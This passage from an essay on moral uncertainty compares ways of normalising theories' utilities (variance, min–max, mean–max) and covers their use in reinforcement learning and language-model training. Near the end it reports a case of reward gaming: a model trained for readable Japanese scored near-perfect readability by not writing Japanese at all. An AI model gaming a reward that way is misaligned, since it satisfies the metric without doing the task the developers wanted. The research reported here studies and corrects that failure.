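Suppose the agent's existing credences, about which we know nothing, give each option a combined value *S*. If a theory *T* then gains a small amount of credence *p*, the combined value becomes *pT* + (1 − *p*)*S*. If *T* ranks option A above option B, this moves A above B only if B was ahead by less than about *p* times the gap that *T* puts between them. For small *p*, the chance of this is proportional to the gap. Averaged over all pairs, the chance that *T* changes the order is therefore proportional to its average absolute gap. Equalising that chance across theories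 gives mean-difference normalisation.

But on most theories, deciding whether a million people die matters more than deciding whether somebody gets a pinprick. The chance of a switch is therefore multiplied by how much *T* gains from it, so the pair separated by 3 now counts nine times as much as the pair separated by 1. The average squared gap between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance, so equalising the expected gain across theories gives variance normalisation.

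The argument could be circular, because it is supposed to provide a scale, but measuring the gain already requires one. The authors avoid this by requiring that gains be measured on the same scale used for making decisions. Doubling a theory's values then doubles both its chance of being decisive and its gain, so its expected gain quadruples, and only one scaling gives each theory the required amount. This is coherent, but for incomparable theories, "equal gain" then means only that the gains are equal in units the method created.

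The proof also needs two technical conditions, which ensure that the chances vary smoothly and that their averages over all decisions are finite, and three assumptions of ignorance:

- shuffling the labels of the options doesn't change the probability of any pattern of combined values;
- no range of combined values is ruled out in advance;
- the chance that an option comes up in a decision doesn't depend on which other options come up.

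The last of these is plainly false in ordinary life, where the choice to lie usually comes with the choice to tell the truth. The first matters more, because it assumes that the combined values are as likely to favour torture as kindness. Nearly every theory that a real agent takes seriously condemns torture, so extra credence in a theory that condemns it strongly will hardly ever change a decision about it. Yet the strong condemnation increases that theory's variance and so reduces its weight on every other question. Variance normalisation equalises influence for an agent that has no idea what its credences will be, but once an agent has credences, its theories' actual influence may be quite unequal.

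Ignorance also seems to explain a result that puzzled Armstrong. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* he says he doesn't fully grasp the meaning of variance normalisation. He credits Cotton-Barratt with showing that, in some circumstances, it resists strategic lying by a party that doesn't know the other parties' utilities. The calculation above suggests why. If a party reports false values, its expected gain is proportional to the average, over pairs of options, of the reported gap times the true gap. Among reports with the same variance, the honest one maximises this average. Under min–max, a party that values three options at 0, 3 and 10 can raise its expected gain by about 8% by reporting 0, 0 and 10. Under variance normalisation, the same lie reduces its expected gain by about 4%. This resistance to lying is much more useful when people bargain than when a single agent weighs its own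 theories.

The authors conclude that variance normalisation is the best method of its kind, because it is the only one that both arguments support. The voting argument contributes more, since it derives the squares from chance and gain, whereas the distance argument leads to variance only if one chooses a distance that squares differences. *Moral Uncertainty* also finds the voting argument more compelling. It is a good argument for variance if one accepts that "say" means expected gain and that the right starting point is ignorance of everyone's credences.

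### Weighting the options

Like mean–max, variance normalisation is sensitive to duplicate options. Armstrong mentions the remedy, which is a measure over the options that makes two versions of one option share its weight. Both the paper and *Moral Uncertainty* use such a measure.

A measure also lets variance normalisation handle many theories that have no best or worst option, such as total utilitarianism, where min–max and mean–max fail. If options worth 1, 2, 3 and so on have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the variance is 2, although there is no best option. The variance is finite only if the weights fall fast enough. Under Armstrong's exponential utilitarianism, value doubles with each extra person, so the weights would have to fall more than fourfold each time.

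The 2020 paper takes the weights from the agent's fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities it would assign to options before it had any evidence. Weights based on current probabilities would change as the agent learned and made decisions, and so would the scale.

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) finds it implausible that what an agent should do now depends on the priors it once had. He also cites Pivato's (2021) review of the book, *Moral Uncertainty, by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord*, for the complaint that the three neither motivate nor justify the measure. Gustafsson thinks they add it only because their method needs it.

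Gustafsson's other objection is that a measure solves the problem of splitting an option but not that of adding one. Suppose a shop that sells red umbrellas starts to stock blue ones, and colour doesn't matter on any theory. Buying a blue umbrella is a new option rather than a way of buying a red one, so it gets its own weight, and the variance changes just as it would without a measure. This objection applies if the available options set the scale, as *Moral Uncertainty* tentatively recommends. In the 2020 paper, the scale depends on all the decisions the agent might face, so the new umbrellas make no difference.

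Mean–max can use the same weights, so duplicates give little reason to prefer either method to the other.

The complaint that the measure lacks a justification is harder to answer, because the weights can decide what the agent should do. In the version of Sophie's case above, variance normalisation lets her lie at 1% credence in absolutism only if the extreme outcomes have less than about four parts in ten quadrillion of the total weight. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't take a position on what determines these weights. They note that for a subjective Bayesian, who thinks rationality leaves people largely free to choose their priors, the measure is a brute fact about the agent's psychology. On that view, two people with the same credences in the same theories could face the same murderer, and only one of them would be allowed to lie.

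## Learning, acting over time and use in AI

All these methods base a theory's scale on a set of options, and the verdict can depend on which set the agent uses. The agent could rescale for each decision, using only the options available then, or fix one scale for every decision it might face. Lockhart's min–max rule rescales for each decision, while MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord want a single scale.

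### A cycle

Part of their case is a small example in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*:

| Option | Theory R (credence 0.4) | Theory S (0.3) | Theory T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent rescales for each decision and has to choose between A and B. With only two options, every method gives every theory the same gap between them, so the agent just adds up the credence in the theories that favour each option. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, so the agent's choices form a cycle.

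If the agent sets the scale over all three options, the circle disappears. Because the theories have the same list of values, they get the same multiplier, so A scores 0.9, B scores 1.0 and C scores 1.1. C now beats A because C is worth 2 more than A under R, while A is worth only 1 more than C under S and T.

The three authors think the cycle is a reason against per-decision rescaling, but not necessarily a decisive one. Their greater concern is that an agent that rescales for each decision ignores how much is at stake on each theory. Whether to tell a lie, for example, may matter little on utilitarianism and a great deal on a Kantian theory. A single scale would capture this difference, but people rarely know where an option lies among all possible options. The authors accept this drawback because they want a standard for what is correct, which need not be a procedure that anyone could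 follow.

### Worse on every theory

Per-decision rescaling does more damage when the agent expects to learn something. In a case from Gustafsson, an agent has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and is about to read a new argument that will favour one of them. Its credence in the favoured theory will rise by a small amount, say to 0.6. The choice it then faces depends on which theory the argument favours:

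| Choice | Value on T₁ | Value on T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| If the argument favours T₁: partisan option | 5 | 1 |
| If the argument favours T₁: compromise | 4 | 4 |
| If the argument favours T₂: partisan option | 1 | 5 |
| If the argument favours T₂: compromise | 4 | 4 |

After rescaling, the partisan option scores 0.6 and the compromise 0.4, whichever choice comes up, so the agent always takes the partisan option. If T₁ is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument favours it, so this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on T₁. By symmetry, it is also worth 3.4 on T₂. Always taking the compromise is worth 4 on both. The agent therefore follows a plan that it knows in advance is worse on every theory it takes seriously. This objection doesn't require comparing the theories, because each calculation uses only one theory's values.

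In the first version, the argument's outcome determines which choice the agent faces, which may seem odd. Gustafsson gives a second version in which a separate chance event determines which one the agent faces, with a similar result. With the same shift in credence, the agent's plan is worth 5.3 on each theory, and another plan is worth 6.

The natural reply is to fix the scale once. Rescaling for each decision goes wrong here because it changes the exchange rate between the theories. The partisan option wins the first choice only if a unit on T₂ counts for less than half a unit on T₁, and the second only if it counts for more than two units on T₁, so no constant rate lets it win both.

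Gustafsson considers several ways of fixing the scale and rejects them all. A scale based on all possible options fails for theories with no upper or lower limit on value, unless the agent weights the options by its prior credences, a fix he also rejects. A scale based on all the plans available when the problem begins gives the right answer in his case, but it makes what the agent should do at one choice depend on what it could have done at the other, which it can no longer reach.

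Armstrong's framework is of this last kind, since he defines utility over complete policies. Gustafsson's case has four policies, and both theories assign them the same set of values (2.8, 3.4, 4 and 4.6), so every method on Armstrong's list picks the compromise throughout. The objection about unreachable options therefore applies fully to his framework. It has less force against MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, because a scale based on every decision the agent might face would stay the same if the other choice in this problem were different. That leaves the complaint about priors, which Gustafsson weakens by concluding that maximising expected value with an arbitrary exchange rate might still be the best approach, provided the rate never changes. A rate based on a prior seems no worse than an arbitrary one.

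### Learning the size of the universe

Fixing the scale in advance also has a drawback, which Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised in a comment under *Best utility normalisation method to date?*. Suppose the agent sets its scale while unsure how big the universe is. It will then put almost all its effort into total utilitarianism if it learns that the universe is bigger than expected, and almost none if it learns that the universe is smaller.

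For example, suppose that under total utilitarianism the agent's best policy gains one unit of value in a small universe and a million in a large one. If the agent gives the large universe a probability of 1%, the expected gain is about 10,000 units, which the agent rescales to 1. The rescaled gain is then about 100 if the universe is large and 0.0001 if it is small. Under a rival theory on which size doesn't matter, the gain is 1 in both cases.

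The two outcomes aren't equally likely. A theory can gain this much influence only through surprising news, because news that had a probability of 1% can raise what is at stake on the theory by a factor of at most 100. But in this example, total utilitarianism loses nearly all its influence through news that the agent was 99% sure it would get.

A total utilitarian might welcome that arrangement beforehand, since influence in the large universe does a million times as much good. Dai had earlier made a similar argument, summarised in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, that a total utilitarian should have agreed to trade away power in our universe for power in universes with far more resources, and might therefore act as if the deal had been made. Dai adds that a total utilitarian may not accept this.

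Armstrong's first proposed fix was to rescale separately for each possible size of the universe, so that total utilitarianism would have the same amount at stake in the small universe as in the large one. He saw immediately that the expected value of the separately rescaled utilities isn't a rescaled version of the original utility, and he ended his reply by saying he would think more.

The flaw is serious because it can make even an agent certain of total utilitarianism choose wrongly by its own standard. Suppose the agent can prepare for only one universe and loses the whole gain in the other. Under total utilitarianism, preparing for the large universe has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, and preparing for the small one has an expected value of 0.99. After the separate rescaling, the figures are 0.01 and 0.99, so the agent would prepare for the small universe. The repair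 also brings back the problem in Gustafsson's case, because rescaling separately for each thing the agent might learn amounts to rescaling for each decision.

In another discussion, Armstrong said that the agent should rescale only once, at a set time. A reader objected that the agent would almost certainly regret doing so. Armstrong thought this was unavoidable for any method that depends on differences in expected future value. If everything at stake under one theory will be settled by tomorrow, and another theory's stakes are ten years away, rescaling today will give the theories very different weights than rescaling in two days.

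### Avoiding the problem

The commenter who proposed making a dollar worth the same on every theory attributed the proposal's failure to a sign error in their own reasoning. In the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, they also suggested giving each theory a share of the resources now and leaving most of the negotiation until people understand the problem better.

Instead of putting moral theories on a common scale, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, have imaginary representatives of the theories bargain. Suppose one theory favours funding fertility treatment and another favours funding contraception. Splitting a donation between the two would achieve nothing by either theory's standards, so the representatives would agree to fund bed nets against malaria, which both consider worthwhile. This approach must address the questions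 about negotiation that Armstrong avoided by considering a single agent.

### Combining one person's preferences

Armstrong wanted a common scale partly for use in AI. In 2019 he set out a research agenda for turning a person's contradictory preferences into a utility function that an AI could safely follow. The weights in the sum now measure how strongly the person feels, rather than credences. In an example from January 2019 he used min–max, remarking that it had no particularly nice properties but that nothing else did either. By August he was using mean–max, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary.

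The August example concerns a hundred people, any number of whom may be smiling. The person whose preferences the AI is combining thinks a world is better the more people smile, but finds it creepy if almost everyone does. Armstrong represents the first preference by a utility that rises by 2 with each smile, and the second by one that stays flat up to 94 smiles and then falls by 2 with each further smile. If both preferences have equal weight, the best number of smiles is 94 under all three of the main methods, but they get there with very different margins:

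| Method | Gap or spread, first preference | Gap or spread, second preference | Weight of one smile above 94 on the second preference, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean–max | 100 | 0.42 | 240 |
| Variance | 58.3 | 1.85 | 31 |
| Min–max | 200 | 12 | 17 |

The margins matter if the person's second preference is weak. If it is a fiftieth as strong as the first, the AI would still have 94 people smile under mean–max, but all hundred under variance or min–max.

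Armstrong also reversed both preferences, so that smiles are bad but a nearly universal smile is good. Under mean–max, the relative weight of the second preference falls from 240 to about 9. At equal weights, nobody smiles. The second preference changes that outcome only if its weight is nearly twice that of the first.

This unequal treatment of opposites counts against mean–max, but Armstrong defends it here. Satisfying a preference against a single world rules out only that world, whereas satisfying a preference for a single world rules out all the others. He thinks it acceptable, even desirable, to give more weight to the preference that rules out fewer worlds. That makes sense for an AI trying to respect many small aversions at once. It is less convincing for moral theories, where a view that one act is uniquely good may be just as credible as a view that one act is uniquely bad.

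Another difficulty, which a reader pointed out, is that the scale depends on how powerful the agent is. An ordinary person might control one eight-billionth of what humanity could one day use. If that person controlled all of it, the gap between the best and worst policies would grow by a factor of eight billion on a theory that values happiness in proportion to resources. On a theory with strongly diminishing returns, it might grow by a factor of only 2 to 100. Armstrong replied that he meant what the person could realistically do. But then an AI would derive different values from two people who differ only in ability.

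### Trolley problems in a grid

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built an early working version of variance normalisation for AI agents that learn by trial and error. Such agents normally learn to maximise a single reward function, but theirs has a separate value function for each moral theory and acts on a weighted sum of these functions.

For each theory *i*, the agent estimates *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), the total choiceworthiness it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then continues with its compromise policy. It chooses the action with the largest value of

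Σ *C*ᵢ (*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *μ*ᵢ(*s*)) / √(*σ*ᵢ² + *ε*),

where *C*ᵢ is the credence in the theory, *μ*ᵢ(*s*) is the average of *Q*ᵢ over the actions available in that state, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The variance *σ*ᵢ² is an average over all the states the agent can encounter, so the agent doesn't rescale for each decision. The method's name, Variance-SARSA, comes from a standard learning rule that updates each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next. If each theory assumed that its own favourite action would follow, its estimates would be too optimistic.

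This scale changes with the agent's credences, which affect its policy and therefore the states it reaches. The variances settled down in the experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman describe a case in which the method can't converge. The dependence on credences also means that the method isn't an individual normalisation in Armstrong's sense.

They tested the method on small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. Their utilitarian theory counts all harm, and their deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. They compared the method with Nash voting, in which each theory gets an equal budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and its votes count in proportion to the credence in that theory.

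- In the basic problem, Nash voting followed whichever theory had more credence, however many people were on the track. Variance-SARSA was more willing to divert the trolley as the number rose. Rescaling for each decision would have removed this sensitivity, since there are only two options.
- In a second problem, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people or do nothing. Diverting it was nobody's first choice but a reasonable compromise. Variance-SARSA chose it when the credences were close, and Nash voting almost never did.
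- In a third problem, the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" that harms a great many people. Neither theory ever favours this, but its presence often changed Variance-SARSA's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Nash voting was unaffected.

The doomsday option is worth −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on the deontological theory, so it widens the range of utilitarian values more. In a single decision with ten people on the track, adding it raises the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley from 50% to about 77%. The threshold is also about 77% under min–max normalisation and 76% under mean–max, but it stays at 50% under random-dictator normalisation. Ecoffet and Lehman note that the agent could delete an option that every theory ranks last, but they see no obvious way to extend this to harder cases.

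### Recent work on language models

Newer research on moral uncertainty in AI has mostly gone in other directions. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) puts the concerns of higher-ranked theories first and uses a separate procedure for theories of equal rank. *MET* (2026) has a language model select from a list of ways to handle moral uncertainty, such as following the most probable theory, maximising expected value or avoiding the most harmful outcome. None of the listed options involves rescaling, so a model that selects expected value has no guidance on how to compare the theories' units.

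*Accounting for Context* (2026) is closer to the philosophers' framework because it weights choiceworthiness functions by credence, but it lets context shape the credences. This can cause the same kind of loss as a changing scale. Suppose an agent has credence 0.8 in deontology and 0.2 in utilitarianism in one context, and the reverse in another. In the first, it can gain 1 on deontology or 3 on utilitarianism, and in the second, 3 on deontology or 1 on utilitarianism. Both times it chooses the gain of 1, which is worth 0.8 when weighted by credence, over the gain of 3, which is worth 0.6. It ends with 1 on each theory when it could have had 3 on each.

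Variance normalisation has also been used to train language models, under another description. Developers who train a model on several rewards at once, such as accuracy and brevity, have to combine them. GRPO, a common training method, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, and rescales the totals within the group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that the reward with the largest variance then dominates training. In one example, a model trained to translate into easily readable Japanese got a near-perfect readability score by not writing Japanese at all. The researchers propose dividing each reward by its standard deviation before adding them up, so that the ranking of answers doesn't depend on any reward's units or zero point.

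*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same remedy and then rescales the sum. *LightningRL* (2026) applies the idea to rewards for accuracy and speed. All three papers rescale rewards within the group of answers to one prompt, so they normalise decision by decision. If a prompt has two answers, a difference of 3 in some reward counts for no more than a difference of 0.1. Training can therefore trade one reward against another at different rates on different prompts, as Gustafsson's agent does in its two choices.

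The GDPO experiments also show that rewards on equal scales needn't have equal influence. With equal weights on correctness and brevity, the share of one model's answers that were overlong on a mathematics competition fell from 85.6% to 0.2%, but its accuracy also fell, from 55.4% to 53.1%. Brevity was much easier to achieve than correctness. Cutting brevity's weight to a quarter raised the share of overlong answers only to 3.9%. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better, raising accuracy to 57.7% with 12.3% of answers overlong.

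These results are evidence that rescaling each reward helps training, but not that variance is the right measure to use. Ichihara and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, compare their method with versions of GRPO that add the rewards first, and neither group tests min–max or mean–max. None of the 45 works that Liu and colleagues cite is about moral uncertainty. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested Armstrong's methods against each other in a language-model agent.
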